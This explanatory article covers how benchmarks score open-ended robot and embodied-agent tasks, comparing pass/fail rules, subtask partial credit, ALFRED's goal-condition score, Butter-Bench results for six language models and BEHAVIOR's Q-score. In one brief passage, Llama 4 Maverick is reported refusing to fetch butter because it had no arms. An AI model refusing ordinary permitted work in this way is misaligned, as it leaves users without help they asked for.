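# Scoring Open-Ended Embodied Tasks by Subtask

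## What makes open-ended physical tasks hard to score

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts through a body, in the physical world or in a simulated one. Examples include the control software of a warehouse robot and a language model that steers a virtual arm in a simulated kitchen. Researchers compare such agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Some of the tasks are open-ended, meaning that the instruction is an ordinary sentence such as "tidy the living room" and many different results, reached in many different ways, would satisfy the person who gave it. To score these tasks, benchmark designers often split them into subtasks and score each one separately.

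A rollout, often called a "trial" or "episode", is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to stop. Its trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and states. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, examines the trajectory or the final state of the world and decides whether the rollout meets the criteria. These decisions are usually summarized as a success rate, the share of rollouts that the agent completed in full. Partial credit means points for a rollout that completes only part of a task.

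Robots in 2026 often complete only part of a task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found robots picking warehouse goods commercially and folding laundry fairly reliably in the lab, but none that had cleaned a kitchen from start to finish. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results that the company Figure published in September, in which its humanoid robots completed 56% of trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes.

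### One instruction, many right answers

Two agents are given the instruction "Bring a cold drink to the person in the study." One takes a can of lemonade from the fridge and sets it on the desk. The other fills a glass at the tap, adds ice and puts it in the person's hand. Most people would accept both, but a rule that accepts both and still rejects bad attempts is surprisingly hard to write, for three reasons.

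The instruction leaves the goal unclear because it does not specify how cold the drink must be, whether beer is acceptable, or whether leaving a can on the shelf by the study door counts as bringing it to someone. Better sensors would not help, because even with a thermometer in the glass, somebody has to decide whether 12 degrees is cold enough. Real benchmarks have the same problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *EmbodiedBench* records contain the answers of 11 models on 969 items in simulated environments, and one item asks for a strawberry to go to "the right receptacle of the left counter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned to use the left drawer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro planned to use the right one. None of the models solved the item, and the score of zero does not show how much of the failure came from interpreting the instruction and how much from movement.

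Suppose the designer now defines the goal as any soft drink below 10 degrees within the person's reach. Several end states are still acceptable, since the drink may be in a can or a glass, on the desk or in the person's hand, and the check has to cover all of them. If it accepts only a can on the desk, because that is what the designer had in mind, it fails a cold soft drink in a glass. This error is a false negative, a valid solution that the grader marks as a failure.

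An agent can also reach each end state by several routes. To deliver iced water, it may fetch the glass first or the ice first, or start by walking to the study to ask what the person would like. A grader that checks only the end state can ignore the route, but the route matters when the designer gives credit for intermediate steps. Suppose the subtasks are to open the fridge, grasp a can, carry it to the study and set it within reach. An agent that brings tap water with ice from a separate freezer scores 0 out of 4, even though it did exactly what the person wanted. An agent that takes a can from the fridge and drops it in the hall scores 2 out of 4. The subtasks were meant to make the score finer, but here they rank the agent that failed above the one that succeeded.

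### What a single pass or fail leaves out

Given these hazards, a designer might prefer to score only whether the person got the drink. Figure took this approach in its home trials. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese-language news report, the robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys in a living room to pass. It got no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a human meant failure. The rule is easy to understand, makes scores hard to inflate, and matches what a customer cares about.

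Such a rule can be written as a product. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory tasks, gives each goal condition (a statement that must be true at the end) a value of 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, then multiplies the values, so one missed condition makes the product zero. Likewise, under Figure's rule, a robot that leaves one toy on the carpet gets the same score as a robot that never moves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a pass can also conceal problems such as retries, human assistance and excessive force, and that 90% success with retries is not the same as 90% success at the first attempt.

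The loss of information gets worse as tasks get longer. When every stage has to succeed, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of completing each stage once the agent reaches it. If the cold-drink task has eight consecutive stages and an agent completes each with probability $p$, the agent's expected success rate is $p^8$. At $p = 0.9$ that is 43%, which looks poor for an agent that is rather good at every stage. At $p = 0.6$ it is 1.7%, and at $p = 0.5$ it is 0.4%.

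Trials on physical robots are slow, so sample sizes are small. *RESETTLE* (2026), a paper on how robots recover from errors, ran 20 trials per task for each method. With 20 rollouts each, there is about a two-in-three chance that the agents with $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.5$ both score zero, even though the better agent completes 1.5 stages on average before it fails and the worse one completes 1.0. Twenty rollouts are too few to establish a gap of that size with any confidence, but the stage counts provide some evidence of it, unlike two scores of zero.

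This is the main reason to count subtasks. The subtask completion rate is the fraction of a task's subtasks that the agent completed, averaged over tasks. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in which instructions can change midway, includes a measure of this kind under the name "goal completion". If rollout $i$ has $k_i$ required subtasks and the agent completes $c_i$ of them, then over $N$ rollouts

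$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{number of rollouts with } c_i = k_i}{N}, \qquad \text{goal completion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{k_i}.$$

A policy's full-completion rate and its average score with partial credit can differ widely. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, a robot policy named π0.5 fully completed only 13.5% of its rollouts on complex tasks but had an average score of 0.44 out of 1. (A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. π0.5 is a vision-language-action policy, a type that Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to robot-arm motions.) In its failed rollouts, π0.5 still earned 35% of the milestones, which are subtasks that count as done once a specified event or state has occurred. Those rollouts therefore contributed about 0.30 (0.865 × 0.35) of the 0.44, more than two thirds of the score,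 whereas a pass-or-fail rule would give them zero.

Papers disagree on whether those rollouts deserve so much weight. *RESETTLE* gives no partial credit on three short tasks, so a robot that grasps a carrot without getting it into the pot earns zero. On a longer task, it gives a third of a point each for picking up a spoon, scooping a bean and dropping the bean into a bowl. *CLAW* (2026), a paper on learned world models for robots, gives partial credit even on two-stage tasks, so a robot that always touches a packet of ramen but never pushes it to the target scores 0.5. A robot that finishes the task half the time and otherwise fails to reach the packet would also score 0.5, though the two are not equally useful. It therefore helps to report both the partial-credit score and the full success rate, as *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*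 (2026) does. *RealDexUMI* (2026), a paper on training dexterous robot hands, is stricter. It records intermediate subgoals to see where rollouts fail, but it does not average them as if they were independent trials, and it keeps full success as the main result.

### ALFRED and the goal-condition score

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms, uses an early and influential form of partial credit. It has 25,743 written directives for 8,055 demonstrations, which average 50 actions each. Each task has goal conditions in a formal planning language, and a program checks them against the simulator when the rollout ends. Task success is 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Goal-condition success is the fraction that hold.

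The worked example, "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on a counter, and the hot slice is the one on the counter. Any slice and any counter will do, so the check allows for several end states. An agent that slices a potato and puts a cold slice on the counter gets 2 out of 4. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) describes this score as measuring completed subtasks, which is slightly imprecise, because the fourth condition requires the second and third to hold for the same slice and is not a separate step. Without it, an agent could heat one slice, put another on the counter and get full marks.

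Early results show both the use of the goal-condition score and its weakness. Shridhar and colleagues' most elaborate baseline completed 4.0% of test tasks in rooms it had seen in training and 0.4% in new rooms, while it met 9.4% and 7.0% of the goal conditions. Human participants completed 91% of the tasks in new rooms. The goal-condition score thus let researchers measure partial progress when the model completed almost no tasks. But a version of the model that received no instructions also met 6.6% of the conditions in new rooms, apparently by handling familiar objects in familiar ways. Tasks averaged only 2.55 conditions, so an agent can meet a fair share of them by accident. Only the difference of 0.4 percentage points between the two versions in new rooms might reflect an understanding of the instructions.

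Shridhar and colleagues also published path-weighted versions of both scores, in which an agent that takes twice as many actions as the demonstration gets half the credit. These versions account for the length of the agent's route but nothing else about it.

Agents improved quickly. By 2022 the best one completed 40% of ALFRED tasks in seen rooms and 36% in unseen ones, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*. Later benchmarks gave partial credit in different ways. BEHAVIOR kept the check on the final state and applied it to a wider range of chores, while Butter-Bench's designers split the single instruction "pass the butter" into subtasks by hand.

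### Finding where an agent fails

Besides comparing weak agents, subtask scores are supposed to show what went wrong. *HINT* (2026), a paper on conveying human intent to robot arms, reports that a policy named Wall-OSS-0.5 fully completed 0% of its rollouts at sorting fruit and vegetables and 5% at inserting pegs into holes, a difference of one rollout in 20. Although these success rates are similar, the finer measures suggest that the policy failed in different ways. In sorting, it chose the right object and target 53.1% of the time and completed 53.1% of the subtasks, so it seems to have carried out its correct choices, and choosing was the weak point. With the pegs, it chose correctly 65% of the time but scored only 25% on the subtasks, and much of that loss came after the choice, in the insertion itself.

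ALFRED has a separate test for this, in which the simulator replays the expert's actions up to a given step and the agent takes over from there. In familiar rooms, a baseline scored 85% on heating an object but only 51% on walking to the right place and 32% on picking something up, with all three figures weighted by path length. Navigation and grasping evidently needed work more urgently. Success at heating is weak evidence that an agent has understood an instruction, because microwaves look and work alike, and a version of the baseline given no instructions scored 87%.

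Credit assignment means deciding which stage, ability or component is responsible for a failure or success. The term has an older and more common meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error from a reward signal. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) describes the problem there as using limited experience to learn how much an action influenced a later outcome. The survey traces the question to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. A training algorithm assigns credit to change the agent's future behavior, whereas a grader or benchmark designer does so to describe the agent as it is, usually for a handful of subtasks instead of thousands of individual actions.

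The two problems share a difficulty, which is that the cause of a failure may occur long before the failure itself. Suppose an agent grips the can badly in the kitchen and drops it in the hall. A good learning algorithm should trace the failure back to the grip. A subtask score will normally mark "grasp the can" as passed and "carry it to the study" as failed, because the can fell during the second subtask. An engineer who reads only the score may then work on the robot's walking instead of its grip.

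## Splitting one instruction by hand: the "pass the butter" test

A designer who splits an instruction by hand has to choose the subtasks, decide where each one begins and write down what counts as passing it. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a small benchmark for a physical robot from the startup Andon Labs, splits the instruction "pass the butter" into five subtasks and tests six language models on them. It is a good case for studying these choices because its designers published the prompts, criteria and scores for every task. The instruction comes from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a robot asks what its purpose is and learns that it passes butter.

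### The robot and the model that steers it

Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind divide a robot's work between two models. An orchestrator, usually a language model, decides what to do next, and an executor, usually a vision-language-action policy, turns each decision into motor commands. Sharrock and colleagues wanted to test only the orchestrator, so they chose a robot too simple to need an executor. The TurtleBot 4 looks like a robot vacuum and has a camera, a laser scanner and software that maps the rooms and steers around obstacles. It has no arms, so people put things on its tray and take them off.

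The language model works in a loop. It receives the robot's state, reasons about the next step and picks one high-level action, which the robot's software carries out. The model can make the robot drive a set distance, turn by an angle, go to a point on the map, take a photo, wait or dock at the charger, and it can exchange messages with people on Slack. The model is instructed in a system prompt that it has no arms and should ask questions only when a task requires it.

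This design settles part of the credit assignment in advance by ruling out failures caused by a clumsy gripper. Movement can still cause failures, because the model chooses how far to drive and turn, and some models did this badly. The robot also still has to operate in real rooms among real people. In Latent Space's 2026 podcast episode *Reality*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a simulation would have been too clean for the test.

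### From one task to six

Butter-Bench began as a single long task in which no movement command could take the robot further than 4 metres, so a model had to choose intermediate stops to cross the office. Because the models consistently failed to do this, the designers could not observe how they performed in later stages, such as handing over the butter.

Partial credit alone would not have solved this problem, because it would have shown that the models got stuck while navigating but not whether they could do the later stages. The designers needed rollouts that began at those stages, as in ALFRED's test with replayed expert actions. Andon Labs got them in a real office by telling the model, for instance, that someone had already given it the butter. The designers kept the 4-metre limit only in the route-planning subtask, and they kept an end-to-end task alongside the five subtasks.

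Every prompt opens with a greeting to the robot, "Hey Andon-E". The rest of each prompt and the criterion for passing are as follows.

| Task | Prompt | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Search | "Some boxes got dropped off near the exit. Can you find them?" | The robot goes to the exit and adjusts its position near a box. |
| Infer | With the robot beside the boxes: "Can you tell me which one has butter in it?" | The model tells the user that the brown paper bag is the likeliest. |
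| Absence | "someone gave you butter. Can you bring it to me?" | The model notices that the user is not at the desk, and either asks for more information or keeps looking. |
| Wait | After telling the robot that it already has the butter: "Deliver it to me and head back to charge." | The model uses the wait tool until pickup, or mentions that it will wait until the user has confirmed the pickup. |
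| Plan | "someone gave you butter. Can you bring it to the kitchen?" | The robot reaches the kitchen, moving at most 4 metres at a time. |
| End-to-end | "Pass the butter" | The robot goes to the kitchen and prompts for pickup. After confirmation it reaches the desk, prompts for pickup there, returns to its charger and docks. |

A rollout passes only if it meets the whole criterion in the time allowed, so tasks earn no partial credit. The end-to-end task had a 15-minute limit, and the staff answered at most ten clarifying questions.

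Two of the criteria are looser than the designers' descriptions of the subtasks. The designers describe Absence as testing whether the model asks where the user has gone, but the criterion also accepts a robot that keeps searching, which is sensible because a person might do either. They describe Wait as testing whether the model waits for the user's approval, but the criterion accepts a model that only says it will wait, so a robot could pass without waiting.

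### What the models scored

Each model did five rollouts of each of the six tasks, or 30 per model. The designers cleared the model's context between tasks and started the robot from the same position each time. For comparison, three people steered the robot through the same tasks from a web page that gave them the same tools as the models. They did not know the tasks or the layout of the office beforehand.

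The table gives the success rates that Sharrock and colleagues report. The last column is recalculated from those figures without the end-to-end task.

| | End-to-end | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Average of six | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 37% | 36% |
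| GPT-5 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 0% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 27% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 40% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 8% |
| Human | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 95% | 93% |

People did far better than any model. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 12 of its 30 rollouts, and no model ever passed Absence. When the models succeeded, they were faster than the people, but the designers built the interface to suit language models.

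These scores are for models from 2025, and more recent tests of language models on physical robots measure different abilities. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) has 16 household tasks that require a robot to touch and handle objects. OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times in the real world. It succeeded in 80.0% of attempts at tasks that mainly require choosing where to touch an object and lining up with it. Its success rate was 47.6% on tasks that also require controlling force during contact, and zero on tasks that require coordinated changes of grip or contact as well. The model often made some physical progress without completing the task.

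That test covers much of what Butter-Bench leaves out. Andon Labs' founders expect language models to plan while other models handle the motors, and they designed Butter-Bench accordingly. But in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading language models at steering physical robot arms directly and describe them as increasingly capable at this. If that continues, a test of planning alone will cover a smaller part of what a language model does in a robot. Neither of the newer studies shows whether a current model would wait for someone to take the butter.

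### Whether the parts add up to the whole

Sharrock and colleagues describe the end-to-end task as a combination of the other five, but its written criterion includes much less. The butter is in the kitchen from the start, so the robot never has to find a delivery near the exit or work out which package contains butter. The destination is a marked place on the map, and the criterion does not involve a user who has left that place. Because the 4-metre limit does not apply, the model can send the robot to a distant point without choosing intermediate stops. The direction of travel also differs, since the robot takes butter to the kitchen in Plan but fetches it from there in the end-to-end task.

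Waiting is the only clear overlap, and it is partial. The robot needs confirmation before it leaves the kitchen. At the desk, the criterion requires the model to prompt the user to take the butter but does not mention waiting for an answer, although the designers' task description includes a confirmed drop-off.

The scores also suggest that the end-to-end task does not test for absence. If passing the whole required passing every part, a model's true success rate on the whole could not be higher than its true rate on any part. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each passed the end-to-end task in two of five rollouts, while all 20 of their Absence rollouts failed. If each model had a true 40% chance of passing Absence, the probability of 20 failures in a row would be $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

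The mismatch is clearest for Grok 4, which scored 40% on the end-to-end task and 0% on Absence, Wait and Plan. In one rollout of Wait, it announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could reply. The same behavior at the desk could pass the end-to-end task as written if Grok 4 had waited in the kitchen earlier.

The end-to-end task also has difficulties that the subtasks lack. Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google trained for embodied reasoning, passed Search every time but never passed the end-to-end task. Three of its five failures there came from asking too many clarifying questions, although the system prompt discouraged them. None of the five subtasks measures whether a model limits its questions. Yet the same model failed every rollout of Wait and Absence, where asking the user a question would have been an easy way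 to pass.

Given the original instruction to pass the butter, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with the robot's lines from the cartoon scene and offered to help with something else. The subtask prompts are more explicit, so they are less likely to trigger this response.

If the subtasks were independent stages in a row, multiplying their scores would predict the score on the whole task. Every model scored zero on Absence, so the prediction for every model is 0%, but four of them scored 40% on the whole task. The prediction for the human operators is 67%, and they scored 100%. The five subtasks are therefore better understood as a sample of the skills a household robot needs than as the stages of passing the butter, and another team might have chosen a different sample.

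### What five rollouts can establish

With five rollouts, a score can only move in steps of 20 percentage points, and it depends heavily on chance. If a model's true success rate is $p$, it fails all five rollouts with probability $(1-p)^5$. That is 33% for a model with $p = 0.2$, 8% for one with $p = 0.4$ and 3% for one with $p = 0.5$. A score of 0% is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do a task.

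The same point applies to the other scores, as the exact 95% confidence intervals below show. Each interval contains the true rates reasonably compatible with the result, assuming the rollouts are independent.

| Passes out of five | Reported score | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% to 72% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 3 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
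| 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |

Most comparisons between two models on one subtask are therefore inconclusive. On Plan, Claude Opus 4.1 passed three of five rollouts (60%) and GPT-5 passed none of five (0%). If three passes were distributed at random among those ten rollouts, all three would go to the same model one time in six.

Pooling the models gives a firmer result, but it describes only the group, not any one model. None of the 30 rollouts of Absence passed, which puts the average true pass rate of the six models below about 12%, at the same level of confidence. The benchmark therefore shows that these models as a group rarely passed Absence, but not why they failed. The robot has to reach the desk before it can find it empty, so a rollout in which it gets lost also counts as a failure to notice the absence.

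The overall averages use all 30 rollouts of each model, but they are still close together. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 12 rollouts, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 11, GPT-5 passed 9, Gemini ER 1.5 passed 8, Grok 4 passed 7 and Llama 4 Maverick passed 2. If we treat the six tasks as fixed, the standard error of Gemini 2.5 Pro's average is about 8 percentage points, and a single rollout is worth 3.3 points. The data support a gap between people and models and place Llama 4 Maverick well below the leaders, but they give little basis for ranking the other five models.

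The human baseline is smaller still, with three operators making one attempt each, and the published figures for it conflict. Sharrock and colleagues give 67% for Wait in their results, 50% for tasks that depend on confirmation in their discussion of limitations, and 100% for social understanding in their conclusion. Three attempts at a single task could produce 67% but not 50%. The conclusion also contrasts the human figure with a score of 10% for "the best models", but 10% is the average of all six models on Wait, and the best three scored 20%.

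The 67% most likely means that one of the three operators did not wait. A Hacker News reader inferred this when discussing lukaspetersson's *Our LLM-controlled office robot can't pass butter* (2025), which announced the benchmark. The reader pointed out that the instructions in the prompt are to deliver the butter and go back to charge, so the operator has to infer the need to wait.

Petersson defended the criterion to Latent Space with the example of a robot that comes to collect a cup and leaves before the person has put the cup on it. The robot has navigated correctly but still failed, and since it had no camera to check for the cup, it should have asked. That is a good reason to require waiting, but if one person in three misses the requirement, the subtask partly measures whether an agent guesses what the designers had in mind. Sharrock and colleagues concede that their communication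 setup was difficult even for people.

### One task more or less in the average

The published average weights the six tasks equally. Without the end-to-end task, GPT-5 falls from 30% to 28% and Gemini ER 1.5 rises from 27% to 32%, so the two swap places. The lead is one rollout in both rankings. GPT-5 has nine passes to Gemini ER 1.5's eight out of 30 with the task included, and seven to eight out of 25 without it.

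Either average is defensible. The end-to-end task includes navigation and waiting, which other subtasks also measure, so including it counts some abilities twice. But it is the only one of the six in which the robot does what the original instruction asks, so its column is the first one to check for whether a robot can pass the butter. The choice of average alone determines which model comes third.

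The end-to-end task also affects one of the study's main conclusions. Sharrock and colleagues compare Gemini ER 1.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and conclude that training for embodied reasoning does not improve results on Butter-Bench. The gap between the two models is four rollouts out of 30. One comes from Wait, one from Plan, and two from the end-to-end task, where Gemini ER 1.5 mostly failed by asking too much. Leaving out the end-to-end task narrows the gap from 13 percentage points to 8.

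The comparison may also fail to isolate the effect of the training, a weakness the designers partly acknowledge. Google says it built Gemini ER 1.5 on Gemini 2.5 but does not specify whether it started from Pro or from Flash, a faster and lighter model. The response times of Gemini ER 1.5 resemble those of Flash. If Google started from Flash, the training may have helped a weaker model without bringing it up to the level of Pro. Measuring the effect of the training would require testing the same model before and after it. Still, the scores give no sign of a large benefit, since Gemini ER 1.5 did not beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on any of the six tasks.

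### Lucky passes and cautious failures

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score on Plan, with three passes out of five, which Sharrock and colleagues attributed to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line towards the kitchen without accounting for the walls. After repeated failed attempts, the robot drifted around a corner to within 4 metres of the kitchen, where a single command was enough to reach it.

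These passes are correct by the written criterion, because the robot reached the kitchen. They are misleading only as evidence of the skill the subtask was supposed to measure, which is reading a map and dividing a route into steps. The designers left them in the results. Without those three passes, Claude's average would drop from 37% to 27%, below GPT-5's 30%. Graders could check the route as well as the destination, or run a simple program that always drives straight towards the kitchen and tries again when it gets stuck. If that program also reached the kitchen in half of its rollouts, a score of 60% would be weak evidence of planning.

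Guessing raises a similar problem in Infer. The robot faced three packages: a paper grocery bag with a sticker about chilling perishables, a sealed cardboard box and a box of soda cans. A model that picked one at random would be right a third of the time and pass at least two of five rollouts 54% of the time. Three of the models scored 40%, including Llama 4 Maverick, which passed no other subtask. Only Grok 4's four passes would be unlikely from guessing, with a probability of about 5%. A score of 40% is therefore not evidence that a model read the sticker, though it may well have.

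Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0% on Infer, and the published example shows how a reasonable approach could earn this score. Claude had identified the grocery bag and tried to get a better view of it. It turned the robot too far, turned back too far, lost sight of the packages, and gave up and returned to base without giving the answer that the criterion requires. GPT-5 drove 0.2 metres closer, took a photo and gave the right answer.

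Sharrock and colleagues are uneasy about this result, because giving no answer is often better than giving an overconfident one, and gathering information under uncertainty is usually desirable. Their point has some force, since a model that guesses at random can expect 33% under this criterion, while one that declines to answer when unsure gets no credit. But Claude gave no answer because it got lost, not because it had weighed the evidence and chosen not to answer, and the user who asked where the butter was received no help. The clearer objection is that the subtask was meant to test visual inference, but Claude failed it by losing track of the robot's position.

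A pass on Wait can be just as hard to interpret. In the successful rollout the designers describe, Claude Opus 4.1 told the user that it would leave once he had taken the butter, and then called the wait tool. It reasoned at that moment that it should wait briefly and then go to the dock. The message satisfies the criterion, but the reasoning suggests that the robot might have left whether or not the user had taken the butter.

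The designers also read the reasoning of all the models and listed each one's typical failures, but these lists do not match the subtask scores well. The only failure listed for GPT-5 is visual comprehension, yet it did comparatively well on Infer, which depends on vision, and failed every rollout of Plan and Absence and four out of five of Wait. The only failure listed for Claude Opus 4.1 is social understanding, although it became disoriented while looking at the packages. An engineer improving GPT-5 as a robot controller would work on its route planning after reading the scores, but on its vision after reading the list.

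Some of this uncertainty comes from the pass-or-fail criteria, which Sharrock and colleagues say miss partial successes and near-misses. In the end-to-end task, a robot that delivers the butter but then fails to dock gets a zero. A refusal also gets a zero, and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused tasks, for instance declining to fetch butter because it had no arms. The end-to-end criterion already lists the stages: reaching the kitchen, getting confirmation, reaching the desk, prompting the user and docking. Scoring each one separately would have shown where the 22 failed end-to-end rollouts stopped, without any extra runs.

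## Scoring the final state of the world

Butter-Bench scores both results and conduct, such as waiting for a pickup. BEHAVIOR, Stanford University's benchmark of simulated household chores, scores only results. As in ALFRED, a program counts how many goal conditions hold at the end. Since nobody has to watch the rollouts, this method can cover far more tasks than Butter-Bench. The current version, BEHAVIOR-1K, defines 1,000 chores, and its simulator, OmniGibson, models doors, liquids and changes such as cooking.

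### From an everyday phrase to predicates

BEHAVIOR defines each chore in the Behavior Domain Definition Language (BDDL). A BDDL file lists the objects involved, their initial states and, last, the goal conditions, which are the predicates that must hold at the end (Rasouli, Wu et al., 2026, *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*). A predicate is a statement that is either true or false of particular objects, such as "the fridge is closed" or "the jar is inside the cabinet".

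One of the chores is "rearranging kitchen furniture". In plain English, its goal has four lines:

1. The first appliance is inside the cabinet.
2. The second appliance is inside the cabinet.
3. The mixer is inside the cabinet.
4. The cabinet is closed.

Each of the first three lines relates one object to one container, so a robot that puts away two appliances gets credit for two. The mixer counts as "inside" on any shelf, even if it is lying on its side. The fourth line concerns a single object and prevents a robot from getting full marks if the door is open. None of the lines specifies a gripper, a route or an order of work.

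The goal is much narrower than the phrase. Its writer took the furniture to be three appliances, took rearranging to mean putting them away, and counted the job as unfinished if a door was left open. Another writer might have wanted the appliances lined up on the counter. According to BEHAVIOR's code documentation, one task can have several definitions with different goal conditions, and an ID number selects the one to load. In competitions, the organizers supply fixed definitions, which entrants may read and use in their systems.

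BDDL identifies objects by dictionary sense. For example, "table.n.01" is the first noun sense of "table", and the label can cover several categories, such as breakfast tables, with several 3D models in each. This lets the same definition work in different houses. Each predicate also needs a test that the simulator can run, so deciding how cold a drink must be, a question raised in the first section, means choosing a temperature threshold.

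### The best-matching option

A goal can allow alternatives. The documentation of the original BEHAVIOR benchmark gives the example "put one apple on a table or put two pears on a table". The software expands such a goal into options, each of which is a complete set of conditions that would finish the task. It calculates the fraction of conditions satisfied in each option and keeps the highest. This is the Q-score:

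$$Q = \max_{o \in O} \; \frac{1}{|o|} \sum_{g \in o} g$$

Here $O$ is the set of options, $|o|$ is the number of conditions in option $o$, and $g$ is 1 if a condition holds at the end and 0 otherwise. An agent that puts one pear on the table satisfies none of the apple option and half of the pear option, so it scores 1/2.

A rollout counts as a full success when $Q = 1$. BEHAVIOR's code ends a rollout when time runs out or the whole goal is satisfied, which makes full success slightly easier to keep than partial credit. A robot is finished once it satisfies all four kitchen conditions, even for an instant, but if it satisfies only three and then knocks the mixer out of the cabinet, it loses credit for that condition. BEHAVIOR's official scoring code, *score_utils*, computes the overall score by averaging $Q$ over each task's rollouts and then over tasks, so a task with one condition counts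 as much as a task with ten.

Suppose the designer of the cold-drink task from the first section lists two options. The can option has two conditions: the can is cold, and it is on the desk. The glass option has three: the glass is filled, it has ice in it, and it is on the desk. The can starts in the fridge.

| What the agent does | Can option | Glass option | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the cold can on the desk | 2/2 | 0/3 | 1 |
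| Sets a glass of iced water on the desk | 1/2 | 3/3 | 1 |
| Sets a glass of water without ice on the desk | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Puts a glass of iced water in the person's hand | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Sets an empty glass on the desk | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Drops the cold can in the hall | 1/2 | 0/3 | 1/2 |
| Does nothing | 1/2 | 0/3 | 1/2 |
| Takes the can out and leaves it to get warm | 0/2 | 0/3 | 0 |

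Scoring the final state improves on the checklist in the first section, which ranked the agent that dropped the can above the one that brought iced water. Iced water on the desk now gets full marks, and dropping the can scores no higher than staying put.

The scores in the lower rows are less satisfactory. Doing nothing scores 1/2 because the can is already cold. An agent that fetches an empty glass has started on the glass option, but its score doesn't show this because the can already provides half a point. An agent that opens the fridge and gets distracted can score lower than one that never moved.

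### Conditions that are true from the start

The scoring rules determine whether real agents collect such free points. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition that the BEHAVIOR team has run since 2025, ranks entries by average Q-score. Its *Evaluation and Rules* for both 2025 and 2026 define partial credit as the fraction of goal predicates satisfied at the end of the episode, with no exception for predicates that already held at the start. Taken literally, this formula gives a robot credit for a closed fridge that it never touched, wherever a closed fridge is part of the goal.

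The results suggest that robots rarely, if ever, get points for conditions that already hold at the start. Four entries in BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) have a Q-score of exactly 0.0000. If just one of the 50 tasks had ten conditions and one of them held from the start, an idle robot would have scored 0.0020. However, these entries may not have submitted results for every task, and the scoring code counts missing results as zero.

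Scores on single tasks are better evidence. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the 2025 runner-up, it scored zero at canning meat. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a far stronger system that scored zero in all 30 rollouts at cleaning a trumpet. If either goal had included a condition that was true from the start, and the software had counted it, the robot could have scored zero only by undoing that condition every time. The designers may have avoided such conditions, or the software may discount them. In October 2025, the organizers announced a fix to how partial credit is assigned, but they did not describe the change (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2025).

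A designer who cannot rule out free points can run an idle agent and publish its score next to the others. The designer can also rescale the scores so that the idle score becomes 0 and full success stays at 1. In the cold-drink task, water without ice would then earn $(2/3 - 1/2)/(1 - 1/2) = 1/3$, and an agent that let the can get warm would score below zero.

### Two years of the BEHAVIOR Challenge

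The 2025 challenge had 50 chores, and human operators took 6.6 minutes on average to demonstrate one. The organizers tested the leading entries once on each of ten hidden arrangements per chore, with different starting positions for the robot and the relevant objects, so each team had 500 rollouts. The top five teams were as follows.

| 2025 rank | Team | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
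| 1 | Robot Learning Collective | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2 | Comet (NVIDIA Research) | 11.4% | 0.251 |
| 3 | SimpleAI Robot | 10.8% | 0.159 |
| 4 | The North Star (Huawei) | 7.6% | 0.120 |
| 5 | Embodied Intelligence | 5.2% | 0.095 |

Full successes contributed 0.124 of the winner's 0.260 Q-score, so more than half of the score came from partial credit on failed rollouts. Partial credit also separated second place from third. Comet completed only three more rollouts than SimpleAI Robot (57 versus 54), but it got much further in the ones it failed.

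Partial credit fits how the winning team, the Robot Learning Collective, explained its failures. The team found that the tasks its robot never completed were partly feasible, but usually contained one step that needed very precise handling or a sequence slightly beyond the model's limits. Longer tasks were harder to finish, but partial success was still quite achievable.

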